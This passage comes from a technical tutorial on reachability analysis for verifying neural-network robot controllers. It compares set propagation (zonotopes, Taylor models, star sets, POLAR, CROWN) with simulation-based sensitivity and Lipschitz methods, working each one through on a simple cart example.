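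Z = { c + α₁g₁ + … + α_p g_p : −1 ≤ α_i ≤ 1 }.

Multiplying it by a matrix M gives

MZ = { Mc + α₁Mg₁ + … + α_p Mg_p : −1 ≤ α_i ≤ 1 },

which is again a zonotope, with no error. To add two zonotopes, add their centres and put their generators in one list. The same sum for polytopes stored by their faces takes a number of operations that grows exponentially with the number of state variables, according to the comparison by Althoff and colleagues, while for zonotopes the growth is linear. The cart's initial set is a zonotope on a line, with centre 1 and the single generator 0.2.

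Zonotopes are always symmetric and convex, and cutting one with a plane usually leaves something that is not a zonotope. A star set has the same form, c + α₁v₁ + … + α_q v_q, but allows any condition on the factors α_i in place of the fixed limits of −1 and 1. In practice the condition is usually a list of linear inequalities, so cutting the set just adds another inequality.

Nonlinear dynamics can bend a convex set into one that isn't convex. A polynomial zonotope allows products and powers of the factors, as in { (α, α²) : −1 ≤ α ≤ 1 }, which is an arc of a parabola. The smallest box around that arc has an area of 2, although the arc has no area.

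A Taylor model is a polynomial p together with an interval I, called the remainder. It encloses a function f over a domain D if f(x) lies in p(x) + I for every x in D. In reachability analysis, x is usually the starting state and f(x) is where the run from x has got to. The model therefore gives more than the set of reachable states, because it also records, to within the width of I, which start leads where. Le, McCandless and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers*, give the rules for calculating with them:

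(p₁, I₁) + (p₂, I₂) = (p₁ + p₂, I₁ + I₂),

(p₁, I₁) × (p₂, I₂) = (p₁p₂, Int(p₁)I₂ + Int(p₂)I₁ + I₁I₂),

where Int(p) is an interval that contains every value of p on the domain. Multiplication raises the degree, so tools cut off the highest terms and move a bound on them into the remainder.

### The wrapping effect

In suitable units, an undamped oscillator sampled eight times per cycle rotates every state by 45 degrees about the origin at each step. If the initial set is the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1], the true set after one step is the same square standing on a corner, and the smallest axis-aligned box around it is √2 times as wide. The next step rotates that box, and the box around the result is wider by another factor of √2. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the computed box is 16 times as wide as the original square.

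This is the wrapping effect. Shorter time steps make it worse here, because each turn uses more boxes. With 16 steps of 22.5 degrees, the final box is about 72 times too wide. A zonotope avoids the problem, since its two generators turn with the square.

Zonotopes also have a wrapping problem, caused by reducing the number of generators. Each step adds generators for the disturbance, so the list grows linearly with the number of steps and the total work grows quadratically. Replacing the list with a shorter one keeps the total work linear, but the shorter list describes a larger set, and the next steps propagate the excess. Althoff and colleagues note that with this reduction, taking smaller steps generally no longer drives the error to zero.

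For linear systems with constant coefficients, their algorithm avoids this by keeping three sets: the image of the initial set, the latest contribution of the disturbance, and a running total of the earlier contributions. Each step multiplies the image and the latest contribution by e^(Aτ) but only adds to the running total, so the matrix never multiplies a set whose description keeps growing. For the sampled cart, the contributions are ±0.01, ±0.009, ±0.0081 and so on, which add up to about ±0.088 after 20 steps. The computation grows linearly with the number of steps and the algorithm adds no error, but no comparable method is available for nonlinear systems.

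### Nonlinear dynamics

Most robots have nonlinear equations of motion, so no matrix carries one set exactly to the next. The usual remedy is to replace f near a chosen point x* by its tangent and bound what is left over:

f(x) = f(x*) + J(x − x*) + L(x).

J is the matrix of partial derivatives at x*. The Lagrange form of Taylor's theorem bounds L(x) by the second derivatives of f on the set times half the squared distance from x*. The algorithm then treats L as another bounded disturbance acting on a linear system.

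For example, suppose the cart's policy were −sin x instead of −x. Near x* = 1, the policy is about −0.841 − 0.540(x − 1), and on [0.8, 1.2] the Lagrange bound puts the leftover between 0 and 0.019. The leftover acts like an extra push less than a fifth as large as the allowed disturbance. Doubling the width to [0.6, 1.4] raises the upper bound to 0.079. The bound grows roughly with the square of the width, so splitting a set in half cuts it to about a quarter on each half.

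This is circular, because the bound on L has to hold wherever the robot goes during the step, and where it goes is what we are trying to compute. Tools deal with this by guessing. Althoff and colleagues describe the procedure for Taylor models, in which the tool guesses a remainder, computes the remainder that the equations produce from it, and accepts the guess if it contains the result. Otherwise, the tool enlarges the guess and tries again.

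Some tools divide the state space into fixed regions in advance and linearise in each one, but the number of regions then grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Others linearise around a point that moves with the set. According to Althoff and colleagues, even this produces too much error when the dynamics do not pull runs together enough. Keeping the quadratic and higher terms of f reduces that error, but the resulting sets are no longer convex, so tools that keep these terms need polynomial zonotopes or Taylor models.

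### Why the input must stay tied to the state

One way to analyze the loop is to combine two existing tools, one that bounds the network's output and another that propagates the dynamics. Chen and Sankaranarayanan see advantages in this approach, because the combination is sound if its parts are, and both parts can be mature software. But if the first tool passes only a range of control inputs to the second, the combination can fail on very easy problems.

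Without any disturbance, the robot holds u for 0.1 seconds, so one step of Euler's method gives the cart's next position exactly, as x + 0.1u. Suppose we know only that x lies in [0.8, 1.2]. The policy's output then has the exact range [−1.2, −0.8]. If we treat x and u as independent, the smallest possible next position is 0.8 − 0.12 = 0.68, and the largest is 1.2 − 0.08 = 1.12. The interval's width has grown from 0.4 to 0.44, even though the policy brings all the runs closer together. Reaching 1.12 would require a cart at 1.2 to receive the weaker input that the policy gives at 0.8, which cannot happen.

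This way, each step multiplies the width by 1.1. If we substitute u = −x before taking the range, the next position is x − 0.1x = 0.9x, and each step multiplies the width by 0.9.

| Time (s) | State and input independent | Dependence kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0.80, 1.20] | [0.80, 1.20] |
| 0.5 | [0.27, 0.91] | [0.47, 0.71] |
| 1.0 | [−0.17, 0.87] | [0.28, 0.42] |
| 1.5 | [−0.63, 1.04] | [0.16, 0.25] |
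| 2.0 | [−1.22, 1.47] | [0.097, 0.146] |

The independent intervals still prove "avoid", because their upper end is at 1.47 after 20 steps and the forbidden region starts at 1.5. One more step would take it to 1.59. They don't prove "reach", because the upper end never falls below about 0.86 and the goal ends at 0.3. The set that keeps the dependence lies inside the goal from the 14th step on and never goes above 1.2, which proves both properties.

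With the disturbance back at |d| ≤ 0.1, the independent intervals can no longer prove "avoid" either, because their upper end passes 1.5 at the 17th step. The computation that keeps the dependence gives about [0.009, 0.234] after two seconds and still proves the whole task.

A zonotope can keep the dependence between position and input by using the same factors for both. If the cart's position is 1 + 0.2α, the input is −1 − 0.2α with the same α, and their combination is 0.9 + 0.18α. More generally, Chen and Sankaranarayanan point out that in a loop without disturbances, the starting state determines both the state and the input at every later time. A tool that represents both as functions of the starting state cannot combine a position from one run with an input from another.

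Manganaris and colleagues report that early closed-loop methods often had large errors. They attribute this partly to boxes, which are a poor fit for the bent and sometimes disconnected output sets of neural networks, and partly to errors that built up when the network and dynamics computations were simply chained together. The early methods they cite include those of Xiang and Johnson from 2018, which bounded a ReLU network's output with a box and passed the box to an existing tool for the dynamics.

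### Enclosing a ReLU network

The cart's network, max(0, −x) − max(0, x), has two ReLU neurons. On the initial set, one is always off and the other always on, so any sensible method handles the network exactly. The hard case is a neuron whose input can have either sign, which happens here if the cart can start anywhere in [−0.4, 0.6].

Interval bounds take each neuron's smallest and largest values and pass them to the next layer. Here max(0, x) lies in [0, 0.6] and max(0, −x) in [0, 0.4], so u lies in [−0.6, 0.4]. That happens to be the exact range of −x, but the bound doesn't record which u goes with which x, so the width again grows by a factor of 1.1 after one control step.

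A linear relaxation encloses the neuron between two straight lines. If its input z ranges over [l, h] with l < 0 < h, then

λz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l), for any λ between 0 and 1.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* how α,β-CROWN uses such lines. It works backward from the output. To get an upper bound, it writes the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons, then replaces each neuron that has a positive weight with its upper line and each neuron that has a negative weight with its lower line. The result is a weighted sum over the previous layer, and the verifier repeats this step until only the network's inputs remain. It gets the range [l, h] of each neuron by applying the same procedure to the layers below it.

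For the cart, the upper lines are 0.6x + 0.24 for max(0, x) and −0.4x + 0.24 for max(0, −x). With well-chosen slopes for the lower lines, u lies between −x − 0.24 and −x + 0.24. This gives a wider range for u than the interval bound does, but it keeps u's slope of −1 in x. The next position is then within 0.024 of 0.9x, so the width shrinks from 1 to 0.948. The interval method gives a width of 1.1, and the true set has a width of 0.9.

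Li and colleagues apply the procedure to the whole step from the current state to the next, treated as a single expression. This keeps the dependence within each step, but only a box carries over to the next step, so the wrapping effect can still enlarge the enclosure. CROWN-Reach, a tool for closed-loop systems, combines linear bounds of this kind on the policy with Taylor models of the robot's motion.

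Star sets can handle a ReLU exactly. If the neuron's input z can have either sign, the analysis cuts the star along z = 0. One piece gets the extra inequality z ≥ 0, and the neuron outputs z there. The other gets z ≤ 0, and the neuron outputs zero. For the cart, this gives the pieces [−0.4, 0] and [0, 0.6], and u is exactly −x on both. However, each such neuron can double the number of pieces, so 20 of them could produce about a million. The analysis can avoid this doubling by keeping the star in one piece and making the neuron's output y a new factor subject to y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l), but this introduces some error.

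The tool NNV uses star sets to analyse the network and zonotopes from CORA, a general reachability package, to analyse nonlinear dynamics. In *POLAR*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2021) criticise this combination because it bounds the network's outputs without approximating the function from inputs to outputs. They argue that it therefore cannot track how outputs depend on inputs around the loop and across several control steps.

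### Enclosing the network as a function

Sherlock and ReachNN approximate the whole network by a polynomial with an error bound. Sherlock builds a Taylor-style polynomial over the current range of inputs. ReachNN uses Bernstein polynomials, which depend only on the function's values at evenly spaced points and therefore work for any continuous activation function, including mixtures within one network. The error can be bounded by comparing the polynomial and the network at sample points, then adding the change that a Lipschitz constant (a limit on how fast the function can change) allows between those points. Both tools pass a formula for u in terms of x to the analysis of the dynamics, which preserves the dependence of u on x.

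The weakness of these methods is that the number of samples they need grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With ten points per input, a grid over six inputs has a million points. Huang and colleagues say that these methods do not scale beyond systems with a few input dimensions.

Verisig avoids sampling by turning the network into differential equations. The sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is a smooth activation function that rises from 0 to 1. Let s(t) = σ(zt), where t is an artificial time. Then

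s' = z s(1 − s), with s(0) = 1/2 and s(1) = σ(z).

Following this equation for one unit of artificial time computes the neuron's output. The complete closed loop becomes a hybrid system that alternates between the layers of the network and the motion of the robot, and Verisig analyzes it with Flow*, an existing Taylor-model tool. This is neat because it needs no separate theory of neural networks. But it has the computational burden of hybrid-system analysis, and according to Huang and colleagues it doesn't scale beyond very small systems. Later versions of Verisig pass Taylor models directly through the network instead.

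POLAR, by Huang and colleagues, also works layer by layer. Every neuron's input is a Taylor model in the starting state of the whole run. The tool replaces the activation function with a polynomial in one variable plus an error bound, then substitutes the Taylor model into it. Using one variable means the number of sample points no longer grows sharply with the number of inputs. Ordinary Taylor expansion needs derivatives, so it fails for ReLU at zero, where POLAR can use a Bernstein polynomial instead. For ReLU, the error has an exact formula. If b(z) is the Bernstein polynomial, the enclosure is b(z) − b(0)/2 with a remainder of ±b(0)/2.

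On the cart's interval [−0.4, 0.6], the Bernstein polynomials of degree one are the upper lines from before, with b(0) = 0.24 for both neurons. The two remainders add up, and u is again −x ± 0.24. With degree two, b(0) falls to 0.144 and the quadratic terms of the two neurons cancel, which leaves −x ± 0.144. A higher degree tightens the enclosure without splitting anything, but multiplying polynomials in many variables takes a lot of computation.

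POLAR also handles wrapping inside the network. Each layer multiplies the accumulated remainder by a weight matrix. If a tool puts a box around the result at every layer, the error grows as it did for the turning square. POLAR instead stores the remainders with the product of the matrices and evaluates them later. Huang and colleagues call these symbolic remainders.

Wang and colleagues, who developed POLAR-Express to succeed POLAR, sort current tools by whether they enclose only the range of reachable states or the function from starting state to reachable state. Their list also includes JuliaReach, a general package like CORA, and RINO, which uses Taylor series in time with interval coefficients.

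| Tool | Set representation | Activation functions | Encloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN with Flow* | intervals and Taylor models | continuous | range |
| NNV | ImageStars, a form of star set | ReLU, tanh, sigmoid | range |
| JuliaReach | zonotopes and Taylor models | continuous | range |
| CORA | polynomial zonotopes | continuous | range |
| RINO | intervals and interval Taylor series | differentiable | range |
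| Verisig 2.0 | Taylor models | differentiable | function |
| POLAR-Express | Taylor models | continuous | function |

Wang and colleagues' classification puts their own tool in the better class, and it seems a little unfair to CORA. They exclude polynomial zonotopes from that class because the zonotopes' factors are not the variables of the starting state. But if a tool uses the same factors for the state and the input, as we did for the cart, it keeps the dependence between them, whatever the factors represent. The dependence must also survive from one operation to the next, and the set representation alone doesn't determine whether it does.

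### The objection that the sets are too loose

Critics of set propagation accept that it is sound but complain that the computed sets often grow too large to prove anything. Manganaris and colleagues observe that the successes so far are mostly on small simulated systems such as quadrotors and simplified cars. Developers have several answers to these criticisms.

The simplest is splitting. If we divide [0.8, 1.2] into nine equal pieces, even the cart computation that discards the dependence can prove "reach" without a disturbance. The rightmost piece then ends at about [−0.01, 0.29], inside the goal. But for a robot with six state variables, nine pieces per variable would mean more than half a million pieces. Splitting also doesn't reduce the effect of the disturbance, so keeping the dependence matters far more for this problem. With |d| ≤ 0.1, independent intervals cannot prove "reach" even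 for the single start 1.2, because their upper end never drops below 0.55.

Splitting works better when the algorithm chooses where to cut. α,β-CROWN splits only the boxes on which its bounds were inconclusive. It can cut the longest side or the side that affects the linear bound most, measured by coefficient times length. Li and colleagues usually prefer the second option, though they say it does not always help. Cutting also tends to make ReLU neurons always active or always inactive within a box. If we cut the cart's interval [−0.4, 0.6] at zero, the relaxation becomes exact on both halves.

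Other methods limit the growth of remainders. After one step from [−0.4, 0.6], written as 0.1 + 0.5α, the linear relaxation gave 0.09 + 0.45α ± 0.024. The α part shrinks by a factor of 0.9 at the next step. But the ±0.024 is a plain interval, so the tool counts it once in the state and again in the input, and it grows by a factor of 1.1. This is the same problem as before, now confined to the remainder. Shrink wrapping avoids it by absorbing the remainder into the polynomial. The expression 0.09 + 0.474α covers the same interval and has no remainder, so all of it shrinks at the next step. The drawback is that α no longer identifies the starting state exactly.

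Preconditioning means choosing new coordinates at each step that fit the current set, so that the boxes around the errors line up with it. For the turning square, coordinates that turn with the square would remove the wrapping completely. Later versions of Verisig use both techniques. Huang and colleagues consider them insufficient by themselves, since substituting one Taylor model into another often causes overestimation even when a tool uses both. They therefore added symbolic remainders.

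Le and colleagues, who include members of the Verisig group, recently used shrink wrapping and symbolic remainders on policies that are not neural networks. Their controllers plan ahead by running a few steps of gradient descent on a cost function at every control update. Each gradient step counts as one more step of the dynamics, so the computation is very long. For their planar quadrotor, five seconds at ten updates per second, with five gradient steps per update, comes to 250 gradient steps. For a cart that balances a pole, the gradient for a single input is a fraction with 31,158 terms in the numerator and 486 in the denominator. They report verifying that both systems converge to a small box around the target from a range of starting states. With plain Taylor-model arithmetic, the enclosures would probably have become too large to be useful long before the end.

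A user can also refine the enclosure itself with shorter time steps, higher polynomial degrees or tighter bounds on each neuron. Sensitivity analysis can also help to tighten the sets. In *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026) enclose the graph of an activation function between quadratic curves instead of straight lines. They fit the curves to sample points, then prove separately that each curve is valid on the whole range, so the guarantee does not depend on the samples. Their examples cover feedforward networks and a case of saturation, where a signal is clipped at fixed limits. For a monotone system, in which a run that starts higher in every variable stays higher, Chen and Sankaranarayanan note that simulating two opposite corners of a box gives precise bounds. The continuous cart is monotone, which is why its exact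 set was easy to find.

This refinement requires settings that are hard to choose. Chen and Sankaranarayanan report that their tool Flow* has vastly different speeds and errors depending on the time step, polynomial degree and other settings. An inconclusive result may therefore be due only to poorly chosen settings.

The last answer is to change the policy. The bounds that α,β-CROWN computes are differentiable with respect to the network's weights, so a training procedure can reward a network for having tight bounds as well as for doing its task. Li and colleagues present several ways of training controllers together with a proof of their behaviour. Le and colleagues did something similar by hand when they gave their gradient descent a decaying step size, partly because it made the controllers easier to verify. A designer who needs a proof can reasonably choose a policy that permits one,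 but this doesn't help someone who has to verify a finished policy they aren't allowed to change.

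## The case for sensitivity analysis: simulating and bounding the spread

A simulator can follow one run of the closed loop very accurately, even if the policy is a large neural network, because it only evaluates the network at one state at a time. Sensitivity analysis builds a proof from a limited number of these runs. You simulate from a few starting points, bound how far runs that start in a ball around each point can drift from the simulated one, and enlarge each simulated run by its bound. If the balls cover the initial set, the enlarged runs together contain the whole reachable tube.

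Girard and Pappas proposed verification by simulation in 2006. Donzé and Maler then used derivatives of the simulated runs to estimate how far nearby runs spread apart, and Donzé later built this approach into the toolbox Breach. Duggirala, Mitra, Fan and colleagues developed C2E2, which uses proven bounds on the spread, and DryVR, which learns the bounds from a black-box simulator.

Part of the appeal is that simulators are mature and separate runs can go on separate processors. Simulation can also produce a concrete counterexample, which set propagation can't do, as Chen and Sankaranarayanan note.

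### The sensitivity equation

Leave the disturbance out for now, so that the closed loop is x' = f(x, π(x)). Suppose we shift the starting state by a small vector v, and let w(t) be the resulting shift at time t. Its rate of change is the difference between the two velocities:

w' = f(x + w, π(x + w)) − f(x, π(x)) ≈ (∂f/∂x + ∂f/∂u · ∂π/∂x) w.

The sensitivity matrix S(t) is the derivative of the state at time t with respect to the starting state, so w(t) ≈ S(t)v for every small v. Substituting this gives

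S' = (∂f/∂x + ∂f/∂u · ∂π/∂x) S, with S(0) = I.

The matrix in brackets is the Jacobian J of the closed loop, evaluated along the simulated run. The term ∂f/∂x is the direct effect of a changed state on the motion, and ∂f/∂u · ∂π/∂x is the effect through the policy. Automatic differentiation computes ∂π/∂x for a neural network. A robot with n state variables has n² sensitivities, so with six variables the simulator integrates 42 numbers instead of 6.

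For the cart, ∂f/∂x = 0, ∂f/∂u = 1 and ∂π/∂x = −1, so S' = −S. The solution is S(t) = e^(−t), which is about 0.135 at two seconds. A controller that updates every 0.1 seconds multiplies S by 0.9 each period, so S is about 0.122 after two seconds.

We can now estimate where a neighbouring run ends up without simulating it:

ξ(t; x₀ + v) ≈ ξ(t; x₀) + S(t)v.

If the closed loop is linear, J is the same matrix everywhere, so the expansion drops no terms and S(t) = e^(Jt) gives the exact shift for v of any size. In a nonlinear loop, J varies with the state, so its values along a neighbouring run differ from those along the simulated one.

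Suppose the cart's policy is −sin x, as in the linearisation example. The run from 1.0 ends at 0.148 with a sensitivity of 0.175, so the estimate for the run from 1.2 is 0.1826. That run ends at 0.1846. The estimate is only 0.002 too low, but the estimated set therefore leaves out a state that the cart reaches. The error is much larger for starts farther from 1.0. For a start at 3.0, where the policy barely pushes, the estimate is 0.50 and the true value is 2.18. *Bounded Verification with On-the-Fly Discrepancy Computation* (Fan and Mitra, 2015) makes the same distinction between strict error bounds for linear systems and less clear ones for nonlinear models.

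### Bounds that hold for every neighbour

A proof needs an upper bound on the spread instead of the estimate. A discrepancy function β(x, x', t) is at least as large as the distance at time t between the runs from initial states x and x', and it goes to zero as x and x' get closer together. A local discrepancy function only has to meet these conditions for initial states in a given region.

The easiest bound comes from a Lipschitz constant. If the norm of J is at most L everywhere, the distance between two runs grows by a factor of at most e^(Lt). But a norm is never negative, so this bound never shrinks over time, even when the runs converge. For the cart, J = −1 and L = 1, so the bound allows the distance between neighbouring runs to grow by a factor of 7.4 in two seconds, when it actually shrinks by that factor.

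The matrix measure keeps the sign. It is

μ(J) = lim_(h→0⁺) (‖I + hJ‖ − 1)/h.

Over a short time h, a small gap w between two runs becomes roughly (I + hJ)w, so its length is multiplied by at most about 1 + hμ(J). If μ(J) ≤ c throughout a convex region that contains both runs, their distance at time t is at most e^(ct) times their initial distance. When c is negative, the system is contracting. For Euclidean distance, μ(J) is the largest eigenvalue of (J + Jᵀ)/2. For the cart, μ(J) is −1 and the bound is exact.

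The bound on the spread depends on how we measure distance. Suppose a heavier cart has position p and velocity v, and its policy sets the acceleration to −p − v. The cart settles to zero, but its Euclidean matrix measure is 0, so the bound doesn't show convergence. If we instead measure the gap between two runs by √(p² + pv + v²), where p and v are now the differences in position and velocity, the gap shrinks exactly like e^(−t/2). A distance chosen so that the gap shrinks in this way is called a contraction metric. Finding one is easy for a linear loop but can be hard for a nonlinear one.

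One can also bound each entry of the sensitivity matrix S by an interval valid for all starts in the ball. The difference between two runs is the average of S over the segment between their starts, times the difference between the starts, and that average lies in the same intervals. With the policy −sin x, all runs from [0.8, 1.2] stay between 0 and 1.2, where J = −cos x lies between −1 and −0.362, so S(2) lies between 0.135 and 0.484. The upper bound is quite loose, since the true range is 0.159 to 0.197, but 0.148 ± 0.2 × 0.484 still lies inside the goal.

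Bounding J required a region already known to contain all the runs, the same circularity that set propagation has to deal with. Recomputing the bound on J along the way gives a much tighter result. After one second, the enlarged run shows that no cart is beyond 0.54, where −cos x is at most −0.86. Using this rate for the remaining second lowers the bound on S(2) from 0.484 to about 0.295.

Before Fan and Mitra's work, users had to supply the discrepancy function themselves. *Model Checking Tap Withdrawal in C. Elegans* (2015), which analyses the nerve circuit behind a worm's reflex, describes this requirement as a barrier for large models. Lipschitz constants, contraction metrics and sensitivity analysis gave bounds, but none provided an algorithm for general nonlinear models. Fan and Mitra's method computes a local discrepancy function automatically along each simulated run.

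### Simulate, bloat, check, refine

*Verifying nonlinear analog and mixed-signal circuits with inputs* (2018) sets out the algorithm behind C2E2. Adapted to a reach-avoid task, it works as follows.

1. Cover the initial set with balls. Each has a centre x, a radius δ and a precision ε for the simulation.
2. Simulate from each centre up to the horizon.
3. Bloat each simulated run: enlarge it by the discrepancy bound plus the simulation error, and enclose the motion between time steps as well.
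4. Check each tube by the forward rules for "avoid" and "reach". If both hold, that ball is finished. If the enlarged set lies wholly inside B at some moment, or the tube never touches A, the policy fails and the simulated run is a counterexample.
5. Replace every undecided ball with smaller ones, increase the precision, and go back to step 2.

As δ and ε shrink, each tube gets arbitrarily close to its simulated run. If every run stays at least some margin m away from B and gets at least m deep into A, then every ball passes once the bloating is smaller than m, and the algorithm stops. It also stops if some run fails by a margin, because a small enough ball around that run's start fails as a whole. The algorithm can refine forever only if the property holds or fails with no margin. Fan and Mitra call their version sound and relatively complete, meaning complete up to machine precision.

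This argument needs a discrepancy bound that goes to zero with δ, and even the crude Lipschitz bound does. A better bound reduces the number of simulations needed.

Robots that switch between modes complicate the analysis because a bloated run may cross a switching threshold that no real run crosses. The tool then has to follow a spurious transition into another mode.

### One simulation or eleven

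For the original cart, with policy −x and no disturbance, one simulation is enough to prove the whole task. A ball with centre 1.0 and radius 0.2 covers the initial set, and the run simulated from its centre ends at e^(−2), about 0.135. The contraction rate is −1, so the radius shrinks to 0.2e^(−2), about 0.027, by that time. Every run therefore ends between 0.108 and 0.162, inside the goal, and no run goes above 1.2 on the way.

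With the Lipschitz constant of 1, the radius grows to 0.2e², about 1.48. The enlarged run then spans −1.34 to 1.61, which touches the forbidden region and is far too wide for the goal.

How many equal intervals would be enough? Let each have radius δ. The rightmost has its centre at 1.2 − δ, so "reach" needs

e^(−2)(1.2 − δ) + e²δ ≤ 0.3.

This gives δ ≤ 0.019. The initial set has a half-width of 0.2, and 0.2/0.019 is about 10.5, so covering it takes 11 simulations. An algorithm that starts with one ball and repeatedly halves the undecided ones ends with 14 intervals after 27 simulations.

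Eleven simulations of a cart take little compute, but a comparable problem with n state variables needs 11 intervals per variable, and so 11^n boxes. For six variables that is about 1.8 million boxes, while the contraction bound still needs only one simulation. The case for sensitivity analysis therefore depends heavily on the quality of the bound. One simulation can replace many when the policy pulls neighbouring runs together and the bound reflects this.

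### Adding the disturbance

Let |d| ≤ 0.1 again, and keep simulating with d = 0. A real run now differs from the simulated one in its start and also in its pushes. If r is the bound on the distance between them, then

r' = cr + 0.1, so r(t) = e^(ct)δ + 0.1(e^(ct) − 1)/c.

With c = −1 and δ = 0.2, the radius at two seconds is 0.027 + 0.086, or about 0.114. The enlarged run ends at [0.022, 0.249], which is the exact reachable set, and one simulation is still enough to prove the whole task.

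With c = 1, the disturbance alone contributes 0.1(e² − 1), about 0.64, which is more than twice the goal's half-width. Waiting less than two seconds doesn't help either, because even for the single start 0.8, the upper end of the enlarged run never drops below 0.46. Three simulations are enough to prove "avoid", but no number of them can prove "reach", because the disturbance term does not depend on δ and smaller balls leave it unchanged. The refinement loop would therefore never stop, even though the property is true by a comfortable margin.

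Fan and Mitra propose input-to-state discrepancy functions for bounded inputs of this kind, which bound the distance between two runs in terms of the distance between their initial states and the difference between their inputs. The circuit paper's tubes are for a given input signal u(t), which is an easier case. In a linear loop, an input shared by every run adds nothing to the gap between them.

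### Kinks in ReLU policies

The derivative ∂π/∂x does not exist where the input of a ReLU neuron is exactly zero, but this usually doesn't prevent sensitivity analysis. A simulated run typically crosses such a kink at an isolated moment. Because the policy is continuous, J jumps at the crossing but S stays continuous.

The main problem is that a neighbouring start may be on the other side of a kink in the policy. Suppose the cart's motor saturates, so that the policy pushes with a force of −x up to x = 1 and with −1 beyond that. A ReLU network can compute this as −x + max(0, x − 1) for positive x. A simulation from 0.9 never reaches the saturated part, and its sensitivity predicts that a start at 1.2 ends at 0.162. That cart actually moves at constant speed for the first 0.2 seconds and ends at 0.165.

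A sound bound must use the worst slope among all the linear pieces that a neighbour could be on. Above x = 1, all carts move at the same speed and the distances between them stay constant, so the rate is 0. After 0.2 seconds every cart is below 1, and the rate is −1. The growth factor over two seconds is therefore at most e^(−1.8), about 0.165, which does cover the missing run.

For a larger network, interval bounds on each neuron's input bound the policy's slope. A neuron that is certainly on has slope 1, one that is certainly off has slope 0, and an undecided one can have any slope from 0 to 1. The resulting bounds can be too loose, as the cart's own network, max(0, −x) − max(0, x), shows. If the cart may be on either side of zero, both neurons are undecided, and treating them separately gives the policy a slope anywhere between −2 and 0. The true slope is −1 everywhere, but a range that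 includes 0 is not enough to prove contraction. Over the two seconds from [0.8, 1.2], the cart never reaches zero, so this problem does not arise.

### Sampling the robustness score

The methods so far bound the states first, then check those bounds against A and B. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties* (Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) instead bounds how fast the STL robustness score changes with the starting state. The score is positive only if the run satisfies the formula, so verification requires showing that it is positive for every starting state.

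For a reach-avoid formula, a run's score is the smaller of its greatest depth inside A and its smallest distance from B. Without a disturbance, the cart's score is 0.192 from a start at 0.8 and 0.138 from a start at 1.2.

This score can't change abruptly. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) shows that when the score of a basic statement about the state is measured as a distance, it changes by no more than the run does. "And", "or", "always" and "eventually" only take minimums and maximums, which can't amplify a change. *Lipschitz Continuity of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Measures* (2023) proves by induction that every formula in its STL syntax, including those with "until", has a Lipschitz-continuous score. A bound on the spread of the runs therefore also bounds the spread of the scores.

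Hashemi and colleagues write the whole calculation as one network. A minimum needs only a few ReLU neurons, since

min(a, b) = ½(a + b) − ½|a − b|, and |a − b| = max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a).

They arrange the minimums and maximums in a tree, which turns any STL formula with a bounded horizon into a ReLU network they call STL2NN. Its depth grows only logarithmically with the length of the run. They place copies of the policy and of a model of the robot in front of this network, one pair for each time step. The combined network takes a starting state and outputs the score.

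The Lip-Verify algorithm divides the initial set into boxes. For each box it finds the lowest score at the corners, ρ₂, and an upper bound ρ₁ on the Lipschitz constant of the score within the box. If the box's diagonal is shorter than ρ₂/ρ₁, the score is positive throughout the box. If a corner has a negative score, the algorithm returns it as a counterexample. Otherwise it divides the box further.

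For the cart, the true constant is 0.135, so ρ₂/ρ₁ is 0.138/0.135, or about 1.02. This is more than the width of the initial set, so runs from 0.8 and 1.2 are enough to prove the task. With the crude constant e², the criterion requires 22 pieces. The criterion is twice as strict as necessary, because every point of a box lies within half a diagonal of some corner. Comparing half the diagonal with ρ₂/ρ₁ brings the number back to 11.

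The constant ρ₁ doesn't come from samples. For each neuron, let δp be the difference in its input between two runs and δz the difference in its output. If the activation function's slope lies between α and β on the relevant range, then

(δz − αδp)(βδp − δz) ≥ 0.

A convex optimiser searches for the smallest ρ for which some weighting of these inequalities implies that the squared difference in the score is at most ρ times the squared distance between the starts. Then ρ₁ = √ρ. Because each inequality holds for all pairs of runs in the box, this bound does too.

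Hashemi and colleagues tested Lip-Verify on three systems whose policies use tanh, a smooth activation function. A simple model has to visit one region and then another. A linear plant, whose coefficients change with time, has to satisfy four "eventually" requirements and one "always" requirement. A quadrotor has to reach either of two regions within 20 steps and stay out of a third.

| System | State variables | Time steps | Boxes | Running time |
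|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tanh model | 2 | 19 | 4, then 16, then 32 | 90 seconds in total |
| Time-varying linear plant | 2 | 50 | 64 to begin with | about 6 minutes per box |
| Quadrotor | 6 | 20 | 64 to begin with | about 125 minutes per box on average |

On the simple model, none of the first 4 squares passed. Of the next 16, 8 passed, and the algorithm divided the other 8 once more. All of the resulting squares passed.

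The quadrotor result is less impressive than "six state variables" suggests. The starting velocities are all exactly zero, so the initial set is a small three-dimensional cube. Most of the 64 boxes took about 40 minutes, but a few hard ones raised the average to 125 minutes. Run one after another, the boxes take more than 130 hours of computing to verify one second of flight.

The results are also limited to robot models that are linear or are themselves small neural networks. The quadrotor model is a network that Hashemi and colleagues trained on 3.7 million transitions. When they tried general nonlinear equations of motion, the bounds on the Lipschitz constant were too loose to give a verdict. The method works in discrete time, so it checks the robot only at the sampling instants.

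If every activation function is a ReLU, star-set analysis works directly on the combined network and requires no Lipschitz constant. Hashemi and colleagues did this for a reach-avoid task with two state variables and 100 steps. The exact analysis took 1,167 seconds and put the score between 0.0150 and 0.0161, which proves that the policy satisfies the task. The approximate analysis took 35 seconds, but its range of −0.032 to 0.026 includes negative scores, so it was inconclusive. On an adaptive cruise controller with six state variables, both analyses succeeded, the exact one in 260 seconds and the approximate one in 24.

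Much of the later work has tried to reduce the computation needed to estimate Lipschitz constants. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), on a topic closely related to the spread between neighbouring runs, cites several examples, including ECLipsE, a compositional method from 2024, and a 2025 paper on improved scalable Lipschitz bounds for deep networks.

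### When the constant comes from samples

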